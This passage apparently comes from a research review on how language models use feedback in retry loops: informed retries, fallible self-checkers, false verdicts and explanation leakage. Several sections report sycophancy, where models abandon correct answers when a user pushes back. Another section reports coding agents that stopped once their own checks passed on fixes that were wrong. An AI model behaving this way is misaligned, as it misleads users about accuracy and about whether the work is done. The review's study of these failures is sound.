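The best evidence that informed retries help large models comes from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The paper mainly studies software that automatically rewrites an agent's tools and prompts, but its baselines also compare informed retries with independent attempts. Three models attempted each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 up to five times, either independently or with each new attempt starting from a summary of the previous one. The summary included the test result when tests were available.

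| Model | Fresh attempts, with tests (%) | Informed retries, with tests (%) | Fresh attempts, no tests (%) | Informed retries, no tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 74.7 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 93.3 | 79.2 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 74.1 | 77.6 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

With tests, a task counted as solved if any attempt passed, so both methods had the same checker and stopping rule. Informed retries beat fresh attempts by 3.5 to 6.2 points. That is only three to six tasks, but informed retries led for all three models, and Opus 4.6 showed a similar lead with ten attempts.

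This is the opposite of what Verma found with small models. Stronger models may learn more from their failures, but the retries also differed in form. These agents started again from a written summary, which may anchor a model less than the full text of a failed program. The budget also counted only attempts, not the work of writing the summaries. Since no condition gave the agents the test result alone, the experiment can't show how much a bare verdict helps them.

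Without tests, the model either chose the best of its five independent attempts by its own judgement or submitted the last of its five sequential ones. The order then reversed, with informed retries doing worse for every model, and GPT-5.4 scored below the 75.3% it had reached with a single attempt. The summaries seem to have helped only when a reliable test showed whether the attempt they described had worked.

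Other comparisons of agents with fresh sampling need more careful interpretation. Dong and Shigida gave models a budget of either $2 or 50 calls for each of 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Independent answers solved more problems than SWE-agent, a system in which the model writes, runs and debugs code over many steps. Both methods had the same budget and judge, but as the researchers describe the set-up, an agent run produces one solution for the judge, while independent sampling can submit dozens and count the first that passes. They limit their conclusion to self-contained problems and note that they tested only one agent system.

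Starting afresh after an attempt has failed also differs from abandoning one still under way. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents to work out what would happen if a system stopped some of them early and started again. Letting the agent continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 settings they tried. An agent that restarts after 20,000 tokens loses everything it has learned about the code, and early signs hardly distinguished failing attempts from successful ones on the same task.

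An option between retrying and starting fresh is to keep the work but clear the conversation. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares these options for agents that had been building software for 8 to 12 hours. One agent that resumed its old session spent the first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes. New sessions that started from the same code ran broader checks and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. The two approaches usually reached similar results in the end, so the old conversation mainly slowed the agent down.

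### When a checker is available in practice

A defender of retry loops can object that many real tasks come with a checker. Unit tests can run a program, a proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof, and a plan validator can simulate a plan, all without a stored answer. For such tasks, oracle stopping is an ordinary part of the system, and a score obtained with it fairly estimates what users will get.

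This objection is right about the gain but doesn't establish its cause. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 40 problems with single answers, 68 with fresh samples and a checker, and 87 when the checker also named the first error. Of the 47 extra solutions, 28 required only the checker and more attempts, and 19 also required telling the model about its error. All 47 are useful to someone who needs a plan. But a developer who can only tell the model "wrong" would probably do better to resend the original prompt, which solved at least as many problems here for less money.

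The distinction also matters when someone moves the system to a task without a checker. The gain from the checker will disappear, and the Terminal-Bench results show that the rest may too.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Most checkers used in practice are not sound verifiers. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4, checking its own answers in the Game of 24, accepted 10.4% of wrong expressions and rejected 20.7% of right ones. These error rates are a bigger problem than they look because GPT-4's first answers in this game are right only 5% of the time.

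Out of 1,000 first answers, then, 50 are right and GPT-4 accepts about 40 of them. The other 950 are wrong and it accepts about 99. Of the 139 answers it accepts, only 29% are right. In general, if *p* is the chance that an answer is right, *f* the share of wrong answers the checker accepts and *g* the share of right answers it rejects,

share of accepted answers that are right = *p*(1 − *g*) / (*p*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)*f*)

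If all problems are equally hard, more attempts can't improve on this figure, because each new batch contains the same mix of right and wrong answers and the loop stops at the first acceptance. With a sound verifier, the same loop would eventually solve every problem. The table applies this calculation to three checkers and gives the scores GPT-4 actually reached with them in the full retry loop.

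| Checker in the Game of 24 | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that are right (calculated) | Problems solved (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound verifier, first error named | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-4, immediate verdict | 10.4% | 20.7% | 29% | 3% |
| GPT-4, reasoning before its verdict | 0.2% | 4.3% | 96% | 32% |

With immediate verdicts, the loop did even worse than the calculation suggests. One reason is that most of the expressions used to measure the error rates were artificial. When GPT-4 judged its own attempts, its verdicts were correct only 71% of the time, and at that rate only about 12% of the answers it accepted would be correct. Another is that some problems are much harder than others, and nearly every answer GPT-4 accepts on the harder ones is wrong.

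When GPT-4 reasoned before giving its verdict, it was a nearly sound verifier for this game and solved almost as many problems as with the real verifier. A model can therefore sometimes replace the answer key, although here checking took 17 times as many output tokens. Reasoning first didn't improve the score on graph colouring. It reduced the share of correct colourings that GPT-4 rejected from 95.8% to 60.2%, but the score in the loop fell from 2% to 0%, compared with 16% for a single answer.

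Coding agents face a similar problem when they write or choose their own tests. In *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code and Codex tried to fix 200 reported bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real software projects. Depending on the agent and the set of bugs, 81% to 100% of the failed fixes had passed the agent's own checks before failing the official tests. Another round of "try again" would not have reached most of these failures, because the agent had already stopped when its own checks passed. Forbidding the agents to run the project's code lowered their success rate by only 1.25 percentage points, which could be chance.

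## Giving right, wrong and neutral verdicts regardless of correctness

In a retry loop with a reliable checker, the model is told "that is wrong" only when its answer is wrong. The loop therefore can't show whether the model evaluates the verdict or just follows it. An experimenter can test this by having the model reconsider every answer and giving it verdicts chosen without regard to the answer key.

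The full design has six cells, because the model's answer is either right or wrong, and the message can call it right, call it wrong, or give no verdict. The two-by-two design already included the true verdicts, so this design adds the false ones. Calling right answers wrong, and comparing the result with a neutral request after the same answers, shows how many right answers the model abandons because it was told they were wrong. Calling wrong answers right shows whether reassurance keeps the model from fixing errors it would otherwise have fixed.

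The accounting identity gives the score for any mixture of messages once the rates for all six cells are known. A standard experiment with oracle stopping and a verdict uses only the cell in which a wrong answer receives a "wrong" verdict.

A model could reasonably treat a verdict as evidence. Suppose it gives its answer a 90% chance of being right and assumes that people who judge its answers are correct 80% of the time. The verdict "that is wrong" lowers the odds in favour of the answer from 9:1 to 9:4, or about 69%, so the model should keep it. If the initial chance had been only 60%, the same verdict would lower it to about 27%, and switching would usually make sense. A model that treats the verdict as an instruction to change its answer would switch in both cases.

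### True verdicts after every answer

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues gave five models true verdicts on their answers to MalAlgoQA, a set of 709 mathematics questions. Each question shows a problem, an answer that may be wrong, and four possible lines of reasoning, and the model has to choose the reasoning that leads to that answer. When a model chose wrongly, the researchers told it so and asked for a revised answer. When it chose correctly, they told it so and asked it to "confirm or reconsider". The elimination baseline is 33.3%, the chance of guessing correctly among the three options left after a wrong choice.

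| Model | First answer (%) | Wrong first answers | Recovery with true verdicts (%) | Gain over revising without verdicts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0 | 177 | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6 | 159 | 16.8 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 141 | 33.4 | 7.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 | 121 | 37.2 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 37 | 41.3 | 1.1 |

All five models kept between 97% and 99.9% of their right answers, so they were clearly responding to the verdicts. However, the verdicts did little to help Mistral correct its errors. It started with 75.0% of its answers right and kept 97.8% of those, which contributes 73.4 points to its final score. It corrected 17.1% of the remaining 25%, which adds 4.3 points and gives the reported total of 77.6%, after rounding. A program that kept every answer called right and picked another option at random for the rest would have scored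 83.3%.

Mistral and Llama fell so far below the guessing rate that chance can't explain it. Tao and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no signal often isn't enough to overturn a confident wrong belief. They also conclude that the strongest models could genuinely correct errors, but the evidence for this is thin. Claude corrected about five more questions than guessing would have, and DeepSeek-R1 about three more. Averaging over ten runs reduces the effect of luck in any single run, but it doesn't make up for the small number of questions to correct, which was 121 for Claude and 37 for DeepSeek-R1. Either model could easily drop to the guessing rate on another set of questions.

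Without verdicts, the models did have some idea of which answers were wrong. They revised wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, yet their accuracy hardly changed. For four of the five, revising an earlier answer was statistically indistinguishable from answering again without seeing it, and Claude did 2 points worse. (The paper states that revision never gave a significant improvement over answering afresh, but its own results include one, a gain of 1.8 points for Claude on a test of reasoning about time.)

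People did better than Claude under the same instructions. Non-expert crowdworkers averaged 83.0% on their first attempt and 88.0% on their second, which they made without any verdicts. Claude started from almost the same score and reached only 87.2% when told which of its answers were wrong.

One possible reason is that the required output format puts the choice before a comment of one or two sentences, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand has to choose before it has written anything. DeepSeek-R1, which does reason beforehand, had the highest recovery rate. The human average may also include people who revised someone else's answer, which would have given them a second opinion.

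### False verdicts in a chemistry experiment

An experiment that sends only true verdicts can't show whether a model would resist a false one. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) sent every verdict whether or not the model's answer was correct. They had trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the product of a chemical reaction, and they tested it on 5,000 reactions after each of three training stages. In the second turn, the model saw its previous answer, without the reasoning behind it, and one of several messages.

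The neutral message asked the model to review its work and either restate or change its answer. The other messages expressed mild doubt, called the answer incorrect, reported that an evaluator had marked it incorrect, or called it correct. The table shows the results after the last training stage, when 41.6% of the model's first answers were right. The last column is calculated from the rescue rates.

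| Second turn | Right answers lost (%) | Wrong answers rescued (%) | Score if sent after every answer (%) | Score with oracle stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral review | 3.6 | 1.8 | 41.1 | 42.7 |
| Mild doubt | 11.7 | 3.9 | 39.0 | 43.9 |
| "Incorrect" | 32.3 | 6.4 | 31.9 | 45.3 |
| "An evaluator marked it incorrect" | 30.1 | 5.8 | 32.4 | 45.0 |
| "Correct" | 2.6 | 1.7 | 41.5 | – |
| Fresh attempt, no message | 25.1 | 17.4 | 41.3 | 51.8 |

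Telling the model "incorrect" after every answer lowers the score by nearly 10 points, while the same message under oracle stopping raises it by nearly 4. The critical prompt showed a similar pattern on BoolQ. True verdicts after every answer would give a score of about 44.3%, because the model would keep nearly all the answers it was told were correct.

Asking the question again from scratch beats all of the messages under oracle stopping, since it corrects almost three times as many wrong answers as "incorrect" does. It also turns fewer right answers into wrong ones at this stage. So the "incorrect" verdict didn't simply prompt the model to try again.

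At the two earlier training stages, the model changed 31.0% and 21.5% of its right answers after "incorrect" and corrected about 6% of its wrong ones. Aneesh and colleagues conclude that it treats negative feedback as an instruction to change its answer rather than as evidence. Comparing 32% with 6% exaggerates the case for this, because the two rates measure different things. Any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a changed wrong answer counts as corrected only if the model finds the right molecule among a huge number of possibilities. The model may have changed far more than 6% of its wrong answers, and the conclusion requires that it changed them about as often as its right ones.

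The messages also differ in the instructions that accompany their verdicts. The "incorrect" message tells the model to find where its reasoning failed and give the correct product, while the neutral message explicitly allows it to keep its answer. A cleaner comparison would add "you may keep your answer" to both messages, or to neither.

After the second training stage, an "incorrect" verdict left accuracy 4.1 points lower than the neutral review did, and after the third stage the gap was 9.2 points. The third stage trained the model to prefer correct reasoning over incorrect reasoning. It made the model's first answers more accurate, but also made the model more likely to abandon them when told they were wrong. The researchers ran each stage only once and tested feedback on only this model, so the increase might not recur with another model or even another training run.

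### From "Are you sure?" to longer replies

Researchers had already been challenging both right and wrong answers for several years, mostly to study *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten models questions from seven classification tasks and then challenged every answer. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

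| Challenge | Right answers changed (%) | Wrong answers changed (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4 | 30.6 | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8 | 36.4 | −8.1 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4 | 68.9 | −22.9 |
| The same doubt from someone with a PhD in linguistics | 43.9 | 57.8 | −17.9 |
| "My teacher told me this answer is wrong. Are you sure?" | 52.2 | 64.2 | −22.8 |

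These figures count every time a model changed a wrong answer, which the chemistry study's rescue rates do not. All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so their responses depended partly on what they knew. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. For most of the others, the gap was much smaller relative to how often they changed answers overall. Claude 1.3, for example, changed 71.4% of its wrong answers and 59.9% of its right ones.

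Adding "I don't think so" to "Are you sure?" more than doubled the number of changes. This is what we would expect if the models treated disagreement as evidence, but it also fits a habit of giving way. The PhD is harder to explain as evidence, since an expert's doubt should count for at least as much as a stranger's, and it had less effect. (A degree in linguistics is admittedly of little use for most of these questions.)

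The drop in accuracy depended partly on which tests Laban and colleagues kept. They excluded any combination of model and task in which the first answers were less than 5 points better than guessing. This is sensible for studying how models abandon right answers, but a model that starts with few right answers has few to change to wrong ones, so the excluded cases were the most likely to show a gain after a challenge.

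More recent experiments usually report both how often right answers are abandoned and how often wrong ones are corrected. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model gave up 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers under pushback, but corrected only 17 and 19 of 136 wrong ones. At those rates, the accounting identity implies that pushback after every answer raises the score only if the model's initial accuracy is below about 25%.

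*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found that the result can depend on how much the model may write before it answers again. After every answer to a four-option question, the model was told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and changed 8.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, those rates rose to 43.2% and 13.6%, and a 1.3-point fall in accuracy became a 5.7-point rise. The longer limit also raised the correction rate from well below to well above the 33.3% expected from guessing among the other three options.

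Lee infers that an uninformative challenge can be useful feedback when the model has room to reason. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the challenge from the effect of the reasoning. The model had to give its first answer as a single letter before writing anything else, but it could write several hundred words of working before its second. The experiment had no condition with a neutral request to explain and answer again. Such a request might have produced the same gain, or a larger one, since it would have given the model less reason to abandon right answers.

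The short replies are better evidence of what a challenge does. In a version of the test that allowed no reasoning before the second answer, Lee adjusted the internal activations of Qwen3-4B to make it keep its right answers. The share of right answers it gave up fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Without room to reason, giving in and correcting errors seem to come from the same tendency to change the answer when challenged. A measure of this tendency predicted the loss of right answers when replies were short, but it added no predictive value when replies were long and the model's reasoning seemed to decide the outcome.

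A model that agrees with a challenge also doesn't always change its answer. OLMo-2 7B began 80% of its long replies on MMLU with an apology or a concession such as "You're right", yet it gave up only 19.7% of its right answers. Counting apologies would greatly overestimate how often this model changes its answer.

### A verdict on an answer the model can't see

In all of these experiments, the model could see the answer under discussion. Ackerman (2025) removed it in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. In the Second Chance Game, a model first answers a set of questions. Later, in a new conversation, it gets one of the questions again with its earlier answer blanked out and the message "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." The message appears whether or not the earlier answer was right. To follow it, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid saying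 it.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed, so the game uses a neutral message as a control: "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% after "incorrect", the verdict accounts for 30 of a possible 80 percentage points, so the model's score is 0.375.

Many recent models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. They were more likely to change answers that initially had low confidence. Ackerman finds this odd, because a model that can predict its own answer should most easily avoid its high-confidence answers. This pattern makes more sense if the model weighs the verdict against its confidence and keeps high-confidence answers.

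For models whose answer probabilities were available, Ackerman also checked which option they switched to. On GPQA, nine models changed their answers significantly more often after "incorrect" than after the neutral message. When they switched, seven of the nine picked their original second choice more often than chance would predict. On a set of factual questions, seven of ten did. This supports Renze and Guven's suggestion that retries may succeed because the model moves to its second most likely answer.

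The verdict also made several models' choices among the options less certain than at first, while the neutral message mostly did not. Those models may have changed some answers only because their choices became more random. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both sets of questions. They changed more answers, picked their second choice more often and became no more random.

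When Ackerman replaced "Choose a different answer" with "Choose again" and removed a related line from the game's general instructions, the models changed fewer answers, although the verdict was the same. Part of the original message's effect therefore came from telling the models to change their answers.

### Measuring the effect on probabilities

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects, because a verdict can make a wrong answer much less likely while leaving it the most likely one. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, measured the probabilities directly in eight small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models played Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

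When a model's move fails, the software running the game normally adds the move and a failure message to the transcript and asks for another move. This changes two things at once, because the transcript now contains the move and also the news that it failed. Gumaan separated them with a *valence-free* message, "Move received.", which acknowledges the move without calling it good or bad. Writing P for the probability that the model makes the failed move next, the two effects are

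effect of writing the move = ln P(after the move and "Move received.") − ln P(before the move)

effect of the failure message = ln P(after the move and the failure message) − ln P(after the move and "Move received.")

The logarithms are natural, so the results are in *nats*. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and adding one nat to a log-probability multiplies the probability by about 2.72. Some moves take several tokens to write, so Gumaan divides each effect by the number of tokens.

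On average, writing the move added 1.34 nats per token to its log-probability, and the failure message added another 0.04. A one-token move that started with a probability of 1% would rise to about 3.8% once it was in the transcript, and to about 4.0% after the failure message. The failure message's effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the message gave a reason, such as "that column is already full", and not just a verdict.

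The average effect was near zero, but the models differed widely, and some responded to the verdict in opposite ways. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the failure message more than doubled the probability of the failed move, compared with the neutral message. For Qwen3-1.7B, which is about the same size, it cut the probability by more than 60%. Having a move in the transcript was enough to make Llama-3.2-1B less likely to repeat it.

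Most of the failed moves in this test were also not the models' own. Gumaan created them by altering a correct move or choosing at random, so that every model faced the same positions, and nearly half were moves the model would have made less than 1% of the time. In a separate test, where the failed move was among the model's own three most likely moves, the record of the failure made that move less likely by 1.34 nats per token (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). When the model always chose its most likely move, it chose the failed move in 32% of cases with the record and 66% without it.

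This second test is closer to an ordinary retry loop, in which the model itself has just chosen the wrong answer. But the verdict can't account for all of the improvement. Across both kinds of move, "Move received." did nearly as much as the failure message to weaken the link between a move's earlier and later probabilities. Writing a move down made unlikely moves more likely and likely moves less likely, whichever message followed. Gumaan acknowledges that some of this would happen after any change to the prompt.

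The results fit the anchoring that Verma found in code repair, but they don't show that larger models behave the same way. The developers of OLMo 2 1B published a version from each stage of training. The copying effect was present before any training on instructions and had mostly disappeared after training on human-style preferences. But after the preference training, the failure message made the failed move somewhat more likely than the neutral message did.

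Gumaan also had two of the models play whole games. When the software deleted each failed move and prompted the model again, 94% of failures were exact repeats of earlier ones, compared with 72% when the failures stayed in the transcript. The models always picked their most likely move, so the same prompt produced the same mistake. Blind resampling is a fair control only if the model samples its answers with some randomness.

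### Evidence or instruction

Huang and Zhang (2026) compare the two explanations most directly in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They tested eleven commercial models in about 760,000 short conversations, each with a question, an answer, a line from the user and a request to answer again. In the control, they deleted only the user's line. They measured the effect of a line as the rate of changed answers with it minus the rate without it, so changes that would have happened anyway cancel out.

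One set of questions asked whether an action in a short story was morally wrong, and the user either stated the opposite view or only disputed the model's answer. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view with some confidence, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to the mild dispute, with an increase of 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the opposite view. Across ten of the models, how much a model gave way to one kind of message was almost unrelated to how much it gave way to the other. A finding about "you're wrong" may therefore not apply to "I think it's the other one", even for the same model.

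Two of the messages were insults, which convey little besides a negative tone. They affected the models less than the messages that politely disputed the answer did. The harshness of a message seems to matter less than whether it casts doubt on the answer.

The lines also had a much larger effect on questions where the model's own repeated answers were divided. A mild dispute changed answers about 37 percentage points more often on those questions than on ones where all 21 earlier answers had agreed. A model that treats the dispute as evidence should behave this way. But almost anything could change the answer of a model that is nearly undecided, so this result alone doesn't show that the model weighed the message sensibly.

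Another set of questions, which had correct answers, required the model to follow two counters through several rounds of arithmetic and decide whether one of them ended above a threshold. On these questions, the same line had opposite effects on two Anthropic models. When the user mildly disputed its answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. It usually redid the arithmetic. Only 15% of its replies showed written calculations in the control, but 70% to 91% did under most of the polite challenges, and the great majority of those replies ended with the right answer.

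Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without recalculating. When the user stated the opposite view with some confidence, and the reply showed no working, it switched to the user's view 98% of the time. It gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. In one published example, it announced a recalculation but showed no working, and its new value was wrong.

"That's wrong" can act as evidence, as an instruction to change the answer, or as a prompt to redo the work. Sonnet responded mainly by redoing the work, which could have been useful even if the user had no idea whether the answer was right. Haiku's response was useful only if the user was right. An experiment that challenged only wrong answers would hide this difference, because the questions have two possible answers, so every switch Haiku made would count as a correction.

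## Measuring what an explanation adds to a bare verdict

Feedback on a wrong answer often explains what is wrong with it. To measure what the explanation adds, an experimenter should have the model retry the same failed questions under two conditions that differ only in whether the verdict comes with an explanation. For the metals question, the model would get the bare verdict in one condition and the verdict with a diagnosis in the other. Both conditions would give it the same number of attempts, the same earlier text and the same room to reason. The value of the explanation is the difference between the two recovery rates.

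Oracle stopping doesn't distort the difference in recovery rate between explanations and bare verdicts, because both conditions benefit from it equally. A bigger risk is that the explanation gives the answer away. A hint that points to the correct answer will raise the recovery rate even if the model learns nothing about its mistake, so it matters who wrote the explanation and whether they knew the answer.

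### Nine models and 1,000 questions

*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) reports the largest comparison of this kind. Nine models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of ten exams in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. Each model then retried only the questions it had got wrong, under several conditions. In the bare retry, it was told only that its earlier answer was incorrect. In the others, it also received a reflection it had written about its error, such as a list of keywords, general advice, an explanation or a worked solution.

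GPT-4's score rose from 78.6% to 82.7% with the bare retry, 87.6% with an explanation and 92.5% with a worked solution. The table shows the scores of all nine models converted into recovery rates. The last column gives the results when the model received every type of reflection with the correct answer left in.

| Model | First answer (%) | Bare retry: errors recovered (%) | Explanation (%) | Worked solution (%) | Correct answer visible (%) |
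|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.2 | 27 | 56 | 71 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 78.6 | 19 | 42 | 65 | 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.1 | 25 | 24 | 27 | 89 |
| Mistral Large | 72.3 | 17 | 37 | 60 | 72 |
| Command R+ | 64.1 | 29 | 36 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 61.7 | 28 | 34 | 38 | 69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.6 | 22 | 51 | 58 | 76 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.6 | 17 | 45 | 36 | 74 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7 | 11 | 23 | 17 | 28 |

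After a bare retry, the models corrected between 11% and 29% of their errors. The exams mix four-option and five-option questions, and guessing at random after ruling out the first answer would correct 33% of errors on the former and 25% on the latter. No model reached 33%, and only three passed 25%.

As with Thought-ICS, that standard is too strict. The published retry prompt includes the sentence "You previously answered this question incorrectly" but not the option the model chose. Unless the model can work out its earlier answer, as many models partly could in the Second Chance Game, the right comparison is a guesser who may repeat the rejected option. Given GPT-4's mix of errors, such a guesser would recover about 48 of 214. GPT-4 recovered 41, and the difference could be due to chance.

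The results behind the average also differed widely between exams. GPT-4 fixed nine of its ten errors on SAT mathematics with the bare retry, which guessing would almost never achieve. These errors were probably slips that GPT-4 was likely to avoid when it recalculated, and explanations and worked solutions did no better. On the medical questions, GPT-4 fixed only 2 of 23 errors with the bare retry but 15 with an explanation. Nearly a third of the worked solution's advantage over the bare retry came from one exam, the LSAT's logic puzzles, where GPT-4 fixed 43 of 67 errors with the worked solution and 12 with the bare retry.

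### A significance test that could not show harm

Renze and Guven report that every type of reflection, including the bare retry, significantly improved every model, with *p* below 0.001. They used McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that went from wrong to right (*b*) with the number that went from right to wrong (*c*). The test statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Only wrong answers were retried, so *c* was zero by design, as the researchers point out. The statistic then reduces to *b*, the number of corrections. In an exact version of the test, 11 corrections with no losses are enough for *p* < 0.001. Picking letters at random would easily reach that threshold, since it would correct about 48 of GPT-4's errors.

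The test therefore gives no evidence that a retry corrects more answers than it makes wrong. If GPT-4 had also retried its 786 right answers and changed 42 of them to wrong ones, the bare retry would have lowered its score.

Comparing one type of reflection with another avoids this problem, because both conditions cover the same wrong answers and the model can do better or worse in either. GPT-4 corrected 90 errors with an explanation and 41 with the bare retry. That difference is significant however much the two sets of corrected questions overlap. So the explanations added something, but the experiment doesn't show that they added insight into the error.

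### Reflections written with the answer in view

The model had the correct answer when it wrote its reflections. The prompt instructed it to explain its mistake and then solve the problem again "based on your knowledge of the correct answer". Afterwards, a program replaced the answer letters and the text of the options with "[REDACTED]".

Redacting the answer from an explanation can hide very little, as the example in Renze and Guven's prompt shows. The question asks for the number of letters in the name of Iowa State University's city multiplied by the number of letters in the name of the state. The example solution says that Ames has four letters, Iowa has four letters, and 4 × 4 is 16. If the 16 is redacted, a model only has to multiply four by four to recover it.

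The medical questions may have a similar leak. Many of them test whether the model knows a fact, and it is hard to explain why an answer is wrong without supplying that fact. This would account for why explanations helped so much on these questions when the bare retry hardly helped.

Renze and Guven acknowledge that their explanations, instructions and solutions leak information indirectly. They argue that redaction removed the direct leaks, since scores were higher when the answer was left in. The higher scores show that redaction removed something useful, but they don't show that little useful information remained. For GPT-4, retries with the answer left in corrected 144 more errors than the bare retry, and retries with only the redacted solution corrected 98 more.

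Less specific reflections helped GPT-4 much less. It corrected five more errors with keywords than with the bare retry, and 13 more with general advice. We would expect this order if the benefit depended on how much of the answer remained after redaction, although a more specific diagnosis should also help more even without revealing the answer.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's results are stronger evidence that the answer itself produced the improvement. Gemini corrected one fewer error with explanations than with the bare retry and five more with solutions, but it corrected 89% of its errors when the answer was visible. Redaction often removed more than the answer, so it may also have made Gemini's reflections hard to use.

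An experimenter could measure how much the reflections leak the answer by telling the model, before it writes its reflection, that a wrong option is correct. If these reflections, once redacted, led the model to that wrong option about as often as the real reflections led it to the right one, most of the benefit would come from passing on an answer. It would be simpler to hide the answer key from the model while it reflects and tell it only that its answer was wrong. This would also be closer to real use, where nobody has the answer to give.

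### Short hints from small models

Shorter hints give away less. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, law puzzles and the plausibility of statements about sport. After a wrong answer, the model saw its own reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a hint of one to three sentences that was not supposed to reveal the answer. When the models tried the questions again with these hints, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on average.

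In a control, they replaced the hint with a statement that the previous answer was incorrect and a request for the final answer. This minimal retry raised accuracy by 2.45% on average. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan warn that some of even this small gain comes from a narrower choice of answers, since "incorrect" rules out one option of several, or one of two. Their results for each model and test give these averages:

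| Type of answer | Average gain from the minimal retry (points) |
|---|---|
| Number | 0.9 |
| Multiple choice | 2.7 |
| Yes or no | 4.8 |

The pattern fits the warning, but the multiple-choice figure depends heavily on one model. Gemma-2-2B gained 13.9 points on the law puzzles and 5.9 on algebra, while four of the nine multiple-choice results show no gain. The yes-or-no figure is more reliable because all eight models gained, five of them by more than 3 points. All these gains are changes in the total score, so they depend partly on how many questions each model had got wrong.

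The hints beat the minimal retry by about 2 points, but the comparison changed more than the content of the message. The model could reason step by step before answering when it received a hint, whereas the minimal retry required it to return only the final answer. Being allowed to reason first could account for the whole difference.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan conclude that if a model can't correct its reasoning with the answer in view, it is unlikely to do so without it. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but their test also required the model to write a hint that would help a later attempt without giving the answer away. A model could understand its error and still be bad at writing such hints. Many of the hints were poor, and the longer ones tended to accompany smaller gains and often contained repeated text or invented continuations of the problem.

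### Adding a placebo

An explanation also lengthens the prompt and changes its format, which can affect a model even if the text is useless. A placebo text, similar in form but with no useful content, can control for this.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) describes a placebo-controlled experiment on three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. It used 290 pairings of a model with a short Python task on which eight earlier programs had all failed. Every condition allowed four new attempts, and a solution had to pass both the visible tests and others that never appeared in any prompt.

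| What the model saw besides the task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |
| A notice of failure | 23 |
| Its failed program and the notice | 8 |
| Its failed program, the notice and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Its failed program, the notice and failed test cases | 26 |
| Failed test cases only | 15 |

Comparing generic bullet points with failed test cases isolates the effect of the feedback's content, because both conditions used the same failed program, notice and number of bullet points. The model solved 22 tasks with the real test cases but not with the generic bullet points, and 7 with the generic bullet points but not with the real test cases, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.004). The real test cases probably didn't help by leading the model to hard-code their results, because with them it passed the hidden tests on 26 of the 35 tasks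 where it passed the visible ones, a higher share than with fresh attempts.

But the real test cases only brought the model back to the level of fresh attempts. Telling the model it had failed made little difference by itself, while also showing it the failed program cut the number of solved tasks from 23 to 8. Verma changed both at once. Testing them separately suggests that seeing the failed program does more damage than being told about the failure. İşcan cautions that the program also made the prompt much longer, so length could be part of the cause.

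The two best conditions, fresh attempts and the test cases, solved mostly different tasks. They had 6 solved tasks in common, and each solved another 20 that the other did not. A developer could therefore try some of each, although extra fresh attempts would also have solved some new tasks.

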